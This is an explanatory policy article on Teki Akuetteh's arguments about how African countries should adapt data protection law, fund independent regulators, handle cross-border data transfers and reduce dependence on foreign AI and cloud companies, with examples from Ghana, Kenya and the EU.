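# Teki Akuetteh on African participation in global AI and data governance rules

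## Teki Akuetteh's work and her case for adapting foreign data laws

Teki Akuetteh is a Ghanaian technology lawyer who argues that African countries should help shape international rules on data and artificial intelligence (AI) instead of adopting rules that others have written. She thinks that, besides passing laws, governments need effective regulators, common positions and a clear idea of what they want. She has said little in public about AI itself, and most of her argument concerns data protection, the field in which she made her career.

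Akuetteh worked for the Government of Ghana on the Data Protection Act of 2012, then became the first Executive Director of the Data Protection Commission, the regulator the Act created. She set up the Commission and left it in July 2017, according to her conference biography, eLearning Africa's *Teki Akuetteh*. She also founded the Africa Digital Rights' Hub, a research and advocacy organisation in Accra. In an undated interview with the Global Economic Governance Programme, an Oxford research programme (*Teki Akuetteh, Africa Digital Rights Hub*), she said she founded it because governments had too few people who understood digital rights well enough to put the laws into practice. She returned to the Commission in 2025 as chair of its board, TechAfrica News (2025) reported.

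### What data protection laws do

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a phone number, a medical record or a trail of locations. Data protection law sets out how organisations may collect, use and share this data, and what rights people have over it. A public regulator, called the data protection authority, enforces the law. Under Ghana's *Data Protection Act, 2012* (GhaLII, 2012), the Data Protection Commission monitors compliance, investigates complaints and keeps a register of data controllers, the organisations that handle personal data for their own purposes.

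The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, is the model for many such laws. More than 60 countries passed data protection laws in the decade to 2021, and almost all of them drew on the GDPR or its 1995 predecessor, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why Data Protection Matters for Development*. The model is attractive partly because companies can trade with Europeans more easily once the European Commission has judged their country's protection adequate.

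These laws also govern much AI, because many AI systems learn from personal data or use it to make decisions about people. Ghana's 2012 Act already lets a person demand that no decision that significantly affects them be based solely on automatic processing. If an organisation makes such a decision anyway, it must tell the person, who can ask it to reconsider. But there is a large exception for decisions made while an organisation is considering whether to enter into a contract, which would seem to include an algorithm's refusal of a loan. The laws do not cover AI that handles no personal data.

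### The argument of May 2021

Akuetteh made her fullest case for adapting foreign laws on 20 May 2021, as one of three opening speakers at a private roundtable of the Center for Global Development, a development policy think tank. Michael Pisa and Ugonma Nwankwo compiled the published account, which summarizes her reasoning mostly in their own words.

She began with the existing models for data law. The European Union has a comprehensive law built on individual rights. The United States has mostly separate privacy laws for particular sectors, and states are increasingly adding their own. China combines elements of both and gives its government significant exemptions for accessing and using personal data.

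Before choosing among the three models, she argued, a government should ask what it wants the law to achieve and what "mischief" it is trying to cure. Lawyers use that word for the harm or defect a statute is meant to remedy. A country troubled mainly by abusive digital lenders, for example, would need different provisions from one troubled by a carelessly run state identity database. The government might choose one model or combine parts of several, but it would have to adapt the law to local conditions and culture.

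In Akuetteh's view, the key issue is whether a country has the resources to carry out its existing laws, and most African countries lack what they need to roll out a GDPR-like system effectively. But she did not recommend the American model of sectoral laws, because it requires parliament to pass several statutes instead of one and leaves people unprotected wherever no statute applies.

Akuetteh's remarks are more useful to legislators as a set of questions than as a design for a framework. She concluded that African policymakers would have to develop a framework that works with scarce resources, but the summary does not record what she thought it should contain or which harm she would address first.

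The other participants shared her doubts about sectoral laws and had stronger ones. They thought most countries would struggle even more with this approach than with a comprehensive law, since each statute can take several years to draft and pass, and regulators' capacity varies by sector. One participant even defended copying, arguing that if every country in a region based its law on the GDPR, the laws would already be compatible. Adapting the GDPR to each country does reduce that compatibility.

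Suyash Rai of Carnegie India, another opening speaker, suggested that where a country has a comprehensive law and a poor regulator, the regulator should focus on the highest risks and the government can bring the law into force in stages. Several participants agreed. This seems to address much of Akuetteh's worry about cost, because a law can be worth having even if a country can't enforce all of it on the first day. But rights that nobody enforces for years do little to build trust, and honest companies bear the cost of compliance while their competitors ignore the law.

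A more recent proposal, Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026), partly combines the two approaches. It recommends keeping one comprehensive law but giving existing sectoral regulators, especially in finance, a larger role under it. South Africa already allows something similar. Its regulator has issued codes of conduct that the banking and credit bureau associations drafted themselves. The obvious risk is that industries will draft codes that favour their own interests.

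### Money, staff and independence

In the Oxford interview, Akuetteh said a regulator needs premises, technology, competent staff, and enough money to make the public aware of its rights. Ghana's Commission obtained World Bank funding to implement the 2012 Act, through the second phase of a project called e-Ghana, but it still did not have enough money. Telecoms companies had hired most of the country's few specialists at salaries the state could not match. The government could employ Akuetteh herself only by paying her through the World Bank project.

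Akuetteh said that people who create a regulator often do not know what it will cost. She recommended that they first decide what kind of institution they are building, then estimate its cost, and then allocate the money before the work starts.

Her interviewer asserted that African authorities have a tenth of the average Western budget. Akuetteh neither disputed the figure nor gave one of her own. The nearest sourced numbers are medians from 2018, which the Center for Global Development took from a study by Fazlioglu for the International Association of Privacy Professionals:

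| Authorities | Median yearly budget | Median staff |
|---|---|---|
| Africa and Middle East | $500,000 | 14 |
| Europe | $2.2 million | 34 |
| Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | $6 million | 50 |

By these figures, the typical African or Middle Eastern authority had between a fifth and a quarter of the typical European authority's budget and a twelfth of the typical OECD authority's. "A tenth" is about right for rich countries as a group but exaggerates the gap with Europe. The staffing gap is narrower than the budget gap. The figures are old and don't separate Africa from the Middle East.

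Money is not the whole problem, and Akuetteh does not claim that it is. She calls independence an extremely crucial feature of an effective authority, and accepts donor support only in forms that protect it. (She advises against direct funding from companies. Her successor, Patricia Adusei-Poku, said in Graphic Online's *Data Protection Centre cries for resources* that the Commission had sometimes appealed for support to the very companies it was supposed to check.)

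Governments can also threaten a regulator's independence. Under the 2012 Act, the President appoints the Commission's head on terms set out in a letter of appointment, and the minister may give the board policy directives. Akuetteh later sued the Attorney General, the Ministry of Communications, its minister and the Commission over her removal, according to MyJoyOnline's *Former data protection boss sues govt others for wrongful dismissal*. She alleged that the removal breached the Constitution, the Data Protection Act and the Labour Act. Niger's government went further in mid-2026, when it approved a decree that dissolved the data protection authority and gave its functions to the justice and interior ministries, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*.

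These cases complicate her 2021 claim that resources matter more than having the right laws. A bigger budget would not have saved Niger's authority. Laws set the rules on who appoints and dismisses a regulator, so their wording matters a good deal on that point.

### African laws since 2021

Data protection laws have spread faster in Africa than the regulators to enforce them. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a survey by a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, counted 44 African countries with data protection laws in April 2026 and 37 with operational authorities. It counted seven with no general law, which leaves three of the 54 countries it covers unexplained. The Gambia's President has since assented to a law on 15 July, according to the National Assembly's bill tracker for the *Data Protection and Privacy Bill, 2024* (2024). Lesotho passed its Act in 2011,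 but as of March 2026 nobody had appointed the commission to enforce it, Cenfri noted.

Enforcement has become more serious elsewhere. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* reports that Nigeria's regulator fined the pay-television company MultiChoice about $500,000 in July 2025. That is as much as the median annual budget of African and Middle Eastern authorities in the 2018 figures. So at least some African states can enforce a comprehensive law against a large company, though Mercy King'Ori of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, told TechCabal that capacity is still most regulators' weak point.

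Several countries with GDPR-style laws have changed them or are considering changes, though participants in the 2021 roundtable expected such laws to stay largely the same for some time. Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a study of seven countries, describes new Acts in Seychelles (2023) and Botswana (2024), and proposals to amend Nigeria's law, which dates only from 2023.

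Angola comes closest to the method Akuetteh recommended, because part of its draft law starts from a particular harm. Lenders across the continent use AI to score borrowers. Angola's draft would require lenders to get consent before processing credit data and to explain the algorithm and criteria behind their decisions. It also has general rules on AI, including a right to challenge a system's decisions and to demand human involvement.

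All this is less clearly a departure from the European model than some commentary suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum itself points out that Angola's rules on credit scoring parallel the EU's AI Act. Botswana's new law adds impact assessments, data protection officers and data protection by design, all found in the GDPR, while Mauritius is revising its law partly to win European approval for data transfers. The model itself is also changing, since the European Commission proposed reforms to the GDPR in late 2025. The choice Akuetteh set out in 2021 has narrowed too. Cenfri reads the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area as obliging states to have a comprehensive law, which would rule out a purely sectoral system.

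### Ghana's unfinished revision

People who know Ghana's system disagree about whether the law or its enforcement is at fault. In GhanaWeb's *Patricia Adusei-Poku shares the hard truth behind Ghana’s privacy laws enforcement* (2026), Adusei-Poku, by then the Commission's former head, blamed gaps in the law and low public awareness. A month later, in the parliamentary debate that followed a statement by Bandim (2026), the MP Hamza Adam said that Ghana had enough laws and that the problem was enforcing them.

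Recent events partly support Adam and Akuetteh. Arnold Kavaarpuo, the Commission's current head, said in Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty* that the Commission registered more organisations in September 2026 than in all its previous years. It did so under the old Act. But registration is a doubtful measure of protection. Some participants in the 2021 roundtable thought it could overwhelm a new regulator without making anyone handle data more responsibly, and Seychelles has abandoned it. The Commission's resources also remain modest. In August 2026 it presented two new pickup vehicles as a step up in enforcement, according to B&FT's *Data Protection Commission steps up enforcement with new vehicles* (2026).

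Ghana's Ministry of Communications has proposed replacing the 2012 Act with the *Data Protection Bill, 2025*, which would go well beyond it. The bill would make personal data the property of the person it describes, which the GDPR does not do. Decisions driven by technology would have to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight. Organisations would have to assess the risks of hazardous processing before starting it and, if the risks proved high, get the regulator's approval first.

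The draft protects the regulator's independence better than the old Act did, though not completely. It would free the regulator from government direction and bar the minister from giving instructions on specific technical or operational matters. But the minister could still issue policy directives to the regulator, and the President would still appoint its head on terms set out in a letter.

Akuetteh's advice to work out the institution's cost first applies most to the Bill's funding provisions. Every approval, audit and risk study would add to the regulator's work, yet the draft sets no minimum budget and lists the same four kinds of income as the 2012 Act: money from Parliament, grants and donations, the regulator's own earnings, and whatever else the finance minister approves.

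Public consultation on the Bill closed on 28 November 2025. According to MyJoyOnline, Abed-Nego Bandim, the MP whose statement had opened the debate, told reporters in March 2026 that the Bill was due to go to Parliament. On 28 October Kavaarpuo still described the 2012 Act as under review. A month later, six MPs announced a separate bill to amend the Act and restrict transfers of health data abroad, according to Graphic Online's *6 members of Parliament initiate private bill to tighten protection*.

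## Moving personal data across borders

Restrictions on sending data abroad, like the one six Ghanaian MPs have proposed for health records, affect ordinary businesses. For example, a company in Accra that answers calls and emails from customers of a retailer in France and another in Senegal needs those customers' names, addresses and orders. Each retailer must have a legal ground for sending these records to Ghana, and French and Senegalese law set different conditions. Ghana's 2012 Act also requires the company to process data from abroad in line with the data protection law of the country it came from.

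### Legal grounds for a transfer

The French retailer's simplest legal ground for sending personal data to Ghana would be an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that another country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. The Commission decides, but the applicant country does most of the work, because it may have to rewrite its law, strengthen its regulator and negotiate for years. Ghana has no adequacy decision, so the retailer needs another ground.

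The usual substitute is standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance. The retailer and the Accra company decide whether to sign them, and they pay for the legal work, such as checking whether Ghanaian law would stop the company from keeping its promises. A firm with twenty European clients needs twenty such contracts. The clauses bind only the companies that sign them, so they cannot prevent a Ghanaian ministry from demanding the records or make up for a regulator's lack of investigators.

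The legal conditions for the Senegalese records are similar but harder to meet in practice. Most African laws also require adequate protection in the receiving country, according to King'ori's *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa* (2025). The sender's data protection authority assesses this, but African authorities have no common guidelines and set their own criteria, even though their laws are much alike. A Nigerian court annulled at least part of a list of approved countries because the assessment behind it did not meet the law's requirements. In Mauritius, the regulator can demand proof of safeguards even when the receiving country's protection is adequate.

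Contracts help less here than in the French case. In June 2025 Rwanda was the only African country with model clauses, so companies elsewhere had to draft their own. The Senegalese retailer could ask each customer for consent instead, but King'ori warns that such exceptions are meant for special cases, and a call centre handles records all day. So a company in Paris may find it easier than one in Dakar to find a legal basis for sending data to Accra.

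The two regulators could also sign a memorandum of understanding, and would pay for the cooperation out of their own budgets. If the Accra company leaked the records of customers in Dakar, Senegal's regulator could ask Ghana's to investigate. But this kind of agreement does not usually authorise companies to transfer personal data. Even regulators may have to find a legal ground each time they exchange it. The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the British regulator (the ICO) and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions leaves each side to check that a disclosure is lawful.

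### The 2022 proposals for Africa and the EU

The Center for Global Development, where Akuetteh has been a non-resident fellow, published the blog post *Upgrading the Africa-EU Digital Relationship* before the EU-Africa summit of February 2022. Her interviewer at the Global Economic Governance Programme said she had recently co-written a post on upgrading this partnership, and she did not dispute it. If this is the post, she shares responsibility for its proposals, but the interview is better evidence of what she herself emphasizes.

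The post argues that both continents would gain from closer digital trade. Africa exchanged more data with the EU than with any other region, and its internet economy could reach $180 billion by 2025. Yet African and EU companies together accounted for only 5% of the global value of digital platforms, against 67% for companies in the Americas and 29% for those in Asia. (The joint figure does not show how small Africa's own share was.)

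The post recommends more consistent laws across Africa on e-commerce, consumer protection, privacy and cybercrime, and stronger institutions to apply them. According to the post, inconsistent national rules are the largest barrier to a single African digital market and put African companies at a disadvantage when they expand abroad. The post also criticises the African Union's digital strategy for naming broad themes without specifying which reforms should come first.

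It asks the European Commission to state publicly its reasons for refusing or delaying an adequacy decision, because African experts had complained that the process was opaque and often seemed to depend on politics and economics. It also asks the Commission to judge a foreign system more by its effects than by its legal form.

Published reasons would help any applicant, since a government can hardly fix a defect it doesn't know about. Asking for the test of effects is riskier for African governments. The test would favour a country whose law differs from the GDPR but works well, whereas many African countries have a GDPR-style law and a regulator too weak to enforce it. If the Commission looked mainly at results, it would have more reason to turn them down.

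### Kenya's talks and the wait for adequacy

No African country had an adequacy decision when the post appeared or by June 2025. Kenya has come closest to getting one. In May 2024, the EU offered adequacy deals at a meeting of African data protection authorities in Nairobi and wanted Kenya to be the first of a group, according to Smith's *Should African states buy into Europe's data protection rules?*. A year later, King'ori described Kenya as still in discussions. She added that several African countries had tried and failed to get a decision, though the article she cites for this predates the GDPR. DataGuidance's *Mauritius* (2023) reported that Mauritius was awaiting the Commission's feedback in July 2023. The country has since begun revising its law.

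Smith lists outsourced business services among the exports that an adequacy decision would help. If Kenya obtained one and Ghana did not, the French retailer would have a reason to move its call centre from Accra to Nairobi.

Adequacy could at first divide the African digital market, though Smith also presents it as a step towards a single market. The Commission examines a country's rules on passing data onward, so Kenya would have to control what its companies did with Europeans' data, including any they sent to a neighbour without its own adequacy decision.

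### Harmonisation without uniformity

In the Oxford interview, Akuetteh said that Africa's main task for the next five years was to harmonise its digital laws and policies. She complained that people on the continent tend to think harmonisation means having the same laws everywhere. She means that countries should work around their differences and use the common ground they already have. Ghana and Senegal, for example, could keep different fines and complaint procedures as long as each accepted the other's protection as good enough for transfers of personal data.

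Akuetteh thinks African data protection laws have a good deal in common. Most recognise a right to privacy, require lawful processing and give people some rights over their data. She thinks the differences arise mainly when countries apply the laws, because some regulators are less independent than others and some enforce less effectively. *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa* (Abdulquadir, 2026), a law thesis comparing Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, similarly finds few deep legal conflicts. It attributes the differences mainly to institutional capacity, regulatory methods and the order in which countries have put their rules into effect.

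Similar laws offer limited reassurance because trust depends on enforcement, where countries have less in common. Senegal's regulator, for example, can't tell from the similar wording of its own law and Ghana's whether Ghana's regulator will act if a company in Accra misuses Senegalese data.

Akuetteh's comparison with Europe does not quite fit her argument. She said the GDPR would not have had the desired impact if only one or two European countries had implemented it. But the GDPR applies directly in every EU member state, so it is much closer to the uniformity she warns against than to the flexible arrangement she wants for Africa.

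### Starting with willing pairs

Akuetteh would start with countries that are ready to cooperate, because it is hard to get every African government to negotiate together. Ghana could seek separate agreements with Senegal, Mauritius or South Africa, and the African Union Commission could encourage such agreements until they formed a network. She pointed out that two authorities can recognise each other without waiting for every other African country to pass a law.

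Akuetteh's example was a memorandum between the regulators of Mauritius and South Africa, which she said focuses on data flows and transfers. South Africa's Information Regulator lists a signing ceremony for the memorandum but doesn't give its terms, so the claim that it covers transfers is based on her description.

A later example is the memorandum between South Africa's Information Regulator and Eswatini's communications regulator, announced in June 2024 (Information Regulator, 2024). It provides for joint research, sharing information on investigations and work towards a harmonised framework. According to ITWeb, its stated aims also include closer cooperation on cross-border enforcement, but none of these terms gives companies permission to send data.

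The memorandum between the South African and Mauritian regulators probably doesn't by itself allow companies to transfer personal data, whatever its terms on transfers. Both countries' laws restrict transfers to countries without adequate protection, as the law firm ENSafrica's *Guardians of privacy* explains, and the regulators cannot set aside those laws. South African companies also need their regulator's authorisation before they send sensitive or children's data to a country without adequate protection, unless an approved code of conduct covers their sector. The memorandum could still be useful, because regulators who have investigated cases together can better judge each other's systems, but each regulator would have to make a further decision before a company could rely on it for transfers.

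The number of possible agreements is another difficulty, since Africa's 37 operational authorities could form 666 pairs. Akuetteh asks only for a network, and a few agreements with major trading partners might meet most of Ghana's needs. Even so, negotiating them one at a time would occupy much of a small regulator's staff, and a company working in six countries might face different terms in each.

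### Continental agreements

A continental treaty could avoid much of this duplication. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, in 2014, but only 14 countries had ratified it by February 2022. It entered into force in 2023 and binds only the states that have ratified it. It prohibits sending personal data outside the African Union without adequate protection, but it has no rule on transfers between member states, as King'ori notes. So even if Ghana and Senegal both applied it fully, it would not settle when the Senegalese retailer could send its records to Accra. The African Union is amending the convention.

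Regional rules have not filled the gap. Ghana and Senegal belong to ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc, which is revising its data protection act. The act restricts transfers to African countries outside the bloc, so it could make sending data easier for the Accra company than for a competitor in Nairobi. But King’ori found that such regional frameworks have had little effect on what national laws contain.

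The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) goes further, with a general rule in favour of data flows in Article 20 of its digital trade protocol. One of the protocol's eight annexes covers transfers. Abdulquadir reads the two texts as obliging states to allow transfers for digital trade, subject to conditions and exceptions. He argues that they require national laws to be compatible but not uniform, which is close to Akuetteh's idea of harmonisation. The exceptions include public policy and essential security, and a government that read them broadly could keep many of its existing restrictions.

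Governments have often been slow to carry out what they agreed at continental level. Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024), in *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, found that governments put national interests first and that the continental texts are often too broad to guide officials. The African Union can do little about this because, as panellists pointed out at a conference Akuetteh's organisation hosted in December 2023, it has no power to punish states that ignore the rules, unlike the European Commission. To gain that power, it would need its members' consent to change its founding treaty. One view at the conference, recorded in Africa Digital Rights Hub's *The Data Protection Africa Summit 2023*, was that countries ratify the AfCFTA because they can see an economic benefit, whereas data protection seems technical and brings in no immediate money. If so, data rules have a better chance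 of being ratified as part of a trade deal than in a separate convention.

Africa's regulators are now working on their own model. The Network of African Data Protection Authorities has a working group on transfers, chaired by Kavaarpuo, the head of Ghana's Commission. In September 2026 he told a summit in Accra about the mechanisms under discussion, according to AIthropology Lab's *Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026). They include adequacy decisions, standard contractual clauses, certification, special authorisation for riskier data, and binding corporate rules, which a multinational adopts for transfers among its own companies. The network had already signed an agreement on harmonisation and enforcement in March 2022 with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, as ITWeb's *Fresh agreement in place to better protect personal data in Africa* reported.

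Common contractual clauses would probably help the Accra company soonest. Ghana and Senegal could accept them before other countries, and later pairs of countries could adopt the same text instead of negotiating a new one. That would keep the speed of Akuetteh's approach and remove much of the duplication. Adequacy findings would take longer because each regulator would still have to judge how well the others enforce their laws. Neither measure would help with the French records, since the EU sets the conditions for transferring them.

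### Keeping data at home

Some African governments set conditions on transfers and also require companies to store data inside the country, a policy called data localisation. Rwanda's law requires local storage unless the regulator authorises a company to store data abroad. Kenya's minister can order companies to process certain data locally to protect the state's strategic interests or its revenue, and Nigeria's regulator can name categories of data that may not leave the country.

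One argument for localisation is that it makes enforcement easier. A regulator can inspect a server in its own country, but needs a foreign authority's help once the data has left. Kavaarpuo similarly argued in his September speech that regulation has real effects only if a company is established in the country. Governments also cite national security and data sovereignty, a country's ability to decide how others store, use and share data from its territory and people. Localisation is a reasonable precaution for a government that does not trust its neighbours' regulators.

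Still, a server's location does not guarantee control over what happens on it. At the same summit, Naa Adoley Azu of the Institute for AI Policy and Governance said that a data centre on national territory is not enough if public institutions cannot audit it, find out about secondary uses of the data, or stop those uses.

Localisation also costs money. Musoni and colleagues cite estimates that data restrictions can cut trade output by up to 7% and raise prices, while data access and sharing can bring benefits worth 1% to 2.5% of GDP. These are general estimates from earlier work and don't measure the cost of any particular African law. If Senegal required local storage, the Accra company would have to pay for servers in Dakar, then do the same in every other country with such a rule. A small African firm can't spread that expense over thousands of customers as a global cloud provider can,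 and the continent, with about 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, has little cheap storage to offer it.

National rules can split markets even where organisations want to work together. Reginald Ankrah, another speaker in Accra, described a health system developed with institutions in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire that ran into incompatible regulations between the two countries. Musoni and colleagues add that countries sharing data across borders could build datasets large enough to train African AI models for particular sectors, which few could do alone.

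Panellists at the 2023 conference thought that data localisation also deepens the mistrust that leads to it, since other countries have little reason to send data to a country that won't share its own. Meta and Google, which benefit when data moves freely, were among the event's sponsors, but the argument applies just as well to two African start-ups.

According to Musoni and colleagues, the African Union's policies discourage strict localisation but accept a conditional form, which lets data leave the country if the sender meets clearly defined conditions. A government could then set much stricter conditions for medical files than for a retailer's order records, which would limit the cost to companies like the one in Accra.

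## Dependence on foreign technology companies

A data centre in Accra still leaves Ghana dependent on outsiders if a foreign company owns the building, the software or the AI models that run there. In her Oxford interview with the Global Economic Governance Programme, Akuetteh said that Africans are mainly consumers of technology from elsewhere, and that most of the digital infrastructure they use is outside Africa. She concluded that the continent needs something entirely different that doesn't rely solely on AI Africans don't own.

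Someone Akuetteh spoke with wondered whether it was too late for Africa to claim any digital resource as its own. She did not say it was, but she found the view painful because it matched what she saw, and she worried that she did not know where Africa should start. If outsiders already own the platforms, data centres and models, they can set the prices and terms for anything Africans build on them. So she wants Africa to think beyond digital technology and find a niche of its own, as she believes the rest of the world has done.

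She did not name the niche, but minerals and clean electricity are two candidates. The Democratic Republic of Congo supplies roughly 70% of the world's cobalt, which goes into AI servers and phones, according to the policy strategist Kambale Musavuli in allAfrica's *Africa At the Digital Crossroads*. He adds that this wealth has brought the country neither prosperity nor autonomy. On electricity, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, would emit 1,964 tons of carbon dioxide a year in Kenya and 14,330 tons in Bangladesh. But Kenya's planned $1 billion geothermal data centre has foreign backers, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. A niche of this kind would give African governments bargaining power, but they would still have to negotiate good terms.

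### Who owns Africa's computing capacity

Recent figures support Akuetteh's description. Africa has 360 megawatts of active data centre capacity, according to an industry report that ITWeb described. Another 238 megawatts are under construction and 656 are planned. Even if companies build all of it, the report forecasts that Africa's tiny share of the world total will stay about the same, because construction elsewhere is so fast. The existing centres are concentrated in a few countries. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya, while Arnold Kavaarpuo, the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, says Ghana has eight.

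Foreign companies own some of the data centre capacity in Africa. The American company Digital Realty owns most of Teraco, a South African data centre company, according to the University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*. Ownership matters because governments have legal power over their own companies abroad. Soy's *Data was never free* points out that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel technology companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world. The Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* notes that Chinese laws can compel firms to help state intelligence. Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run the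 facilities.

The African company Cassava Technologies also plans to spend up to $720 million on AI infrastructure in five countries, according to The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026). Its partner is the American chipmaker NVIDIA, so even an African-owned AI data centre depends on a foreign supplier for its most important component. All the GPUs in Africa still amount to less than a single campus planned in the United Arab Emirates, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*.

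Ghana's government wants its own AI computing centre, and President Mahama promised $250 million for one in April 2026, according to the Information Services Department's *Gov’t to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre*. Sam George, the communications minister, said in October that the government was still procuring the equipment and expected to finish the first phase in 24 months, according to The Independent Ghana's *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026). He said that Ghana's researchers, universities and businesses were buying "tokens and capacity outside the country". Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge. He also called it wishful thinking to expect the project to meet all of Ghana's AI needs within two years.

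### Conditions in public contracts

African governments will keep buying from foreign companies until Africa owns more of this technology, and Akuetteh offered advice on how they should buy it. When a government hires a company such as Amazon or Huawei, she said, the call for proposals should include data protection and cybersecurity requirements, and officials should judge bidders on them. The work plan should also include a data protection impact assessment, done before anyone uses the system, to identify risks to people's personal data and ways to reduce them.

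An education ministry that wants to buy an AI tutor for secondary schools would first list the data involved, such as pupils' names, ages and marks, and everything they type. Its call for proposals would then require each bidder to submit a draft impact assessment stating where the company will store these records, which subcontractors can see them, and whether it will train its models on them.

The weight given to these answers can decide who wins. Suppose two bidders offer tutors that teach equally well. The first is cheaper and earns full marks for price but only 40% of the marks for data protection. The second earns 85% for price and 90% for data protection. If price counts for 40 points and data protection for 20, the second bidder wins by 52 points to 48. If price counts for 55 and data protection for 5, the first wins by 57 to about 51. A ministry can include Akuetteh's conditions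 in a tender but give them so little weight that they are unlikely to affect the result.

The winner's promises would then become terms of the contract. The company would complete the impact assessment before any pupil logged in. If the assessment showed, for example, that pupils tell the tutor about illness or trouble at home, the company might have to delete conversations after 30 days and stop its staff from reading them. The ministry could hold back the first payment until the company had made these changes.

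A year later, an independent auditor could check whether the backups still contain a sample of conversations the company should have deleted, and examine the logs to see who has opened pupils' files. If the company had broken its promises, the ministry could withhold payment or end the contract. But that threat is credible only if the ministry can move its records to another supplier, so the original tender should require the company to export them in a usable format. Akuetteh did not discuss audits or changes of supplier in the interview, but her conditions would be hard to enforce without them.

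A contract can't override a foreign government's legal powers. The ministry could encrypt stored files and keep the keys, so the company would have nothing readable to hand over. Data sent to an AI tutor is harder to protect this way, because the tutor has to process a pupil's question in readable form to answer it. For the tutor, the ministry would have to choose a supplier whose home government it trusts, or run a freely available model on servers it controls.

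### Partnerships without a tender

Akuetteh's method also depends on a tender, and governments often deal with technology companies without one. Adams (2026) reported in *Ghana signs MOU with ‘Google for Education’ to strengthen digital literacy* that Ghana's education minister signed a memorandum of understanding with Google for Education in May 2026. The ministry said in a statement that the partnership would bring advanced AI into teaching across the country. If a company offers its service free or through a partnership like this, officials may never compare rival bids, and so may miss the easiest time to set conditions. A ministry could avoid this by requiring the same impact assessment for a gift as for a purchase.

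Google's work with Ghana extends beyond schools. At the company's Accra office in June, the communications minister announced the return of Street View, described 100,000 scholarships for Google's training courses and called the partnership "a strategic necessity" (George, 2026, *Google Public Policy Forum Keynote Remarks*). Two months earlier, Mahama had said that Ghana would not remain a passive consumer of new technologies (Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, 2026, *Ghana launches national AI strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth*). The partnership fits that aim better if the training helps Ghanaians build their own systems than if it mainly teaches them to use Google's.

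Ghana has other potential partners. Georgetown University's Africa-China Initiative notes that representatives of Meta, Huawei and several governments have visited the ministry, and that Ghana has a $1 billion memorandum with the United Arab Emirates for a technology hub. This competition should help Ghana get better terms. But Musavuli warns that the hub, planned for a free zone, may be partly outside the authority of Ghana's regulators. If so, Ghana would have attracted the investment by giving up some of the control that Akuetteh wants governments to keep.

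### Foreign consultants and local lawyers

African countries can also depend on foreign consultants to draft their laws. Akuetteh said that the World Bank's consultancy rules require international competitive bidding for some projects because of their cost, and that non-Africans often carry them out. While working for the Bank, she and her colleagues added requirements for local knowledge. For example, a foreign consultant drafting a law in Ghana had to work with a local law firm that knew the legal system.

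Requiring consultants to hire local lawyers is an inexpensive way to catch provisions that would not work in Ghanaian courts, and it gives those lawyers experience they can use on the next project. A consultant could still hire a local firm for its name and ignore its advice. Naming the Ghanaian lawyers in the bid and specifying which parts they will draft would make that harder. Akuetteh is a senior partner at an Accra law firm, so her profession would gain from the rule, though that does not make the rule a bad one.

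### WhatsApp and weak bargaining power

Contract terms protect people only when a government is the customer. Most Africans deal with foreign platforms directly and accept whatever terms the company offers. Speakers other than Akuetteh at the Center for Global Development's 2021 roundtable gave WhatsApp as an example. By their account, WhatsApp had long allowed its parent company, Facebook, to receive data about users' commercial activity and use it to target advertising. When WhatsApp updated its terms, it said it would not force Europeans to agree to share personal information. It offered no African country the same choice, although many had laws similar to Europe's.

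One participant thought this was because African countries, unlike EU members, "did not speak with one voice". Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa similarly said that most African countries have minimal power over technology companies on their own and would have more if they acted together. Another participant pointed to Latin America, where at least four data protection authorities separately asked WhatsApp to suspend the update. The authorities knew they probably could not stop it, but their requests together put more pressure on the company.

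The dispute is good evidence that similar laws do not bring similar treatment. It's weaker evidence that Africa's lack of unity explains the difference, because the EU also has rich consumers and regulators with far more money. African governments could agree on a common position and still have trouble enforcing it.

A country acting alone can sometimes enforce its rules on a foreign technology company. Soy notes that Kenya's High Court suspended the iris-scanning campaign of Worldcoin, a digital identity project, and ordered the deletion of biometric data. Worldcoin had to scan Kenyans' eyes in person, which made it easier for a court to stop than a messaging service run from abroad. For companies like WhatsApp, participants at the roundtable suggested a public register of firms that break data rules, since bad publicity might hurt them more than any fine an African regulator could impose.

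### Corporate money for regulators and advocates

Akuetteh advises against direct corporate funding of regulators, though she notes that the law typically allows it. A regulator that relied on Google's money might hesitate to investigate Google. She does not object to companies spending money on data protection in the systems they sell to governments, because that spending does not make the regulator's budget depend on them.

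Her rule does not cover advocacy groups such as her own. Meta, Google, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and others sponsored her group's 2023 summit. An advocacy group can't fine anyone, so a sponsor has less to gain from influencing it. But Akuetteh wants civil society to do research, shape policy and hold governments to account, and a group that depended on Meta might avoid research that would embarrass the company.

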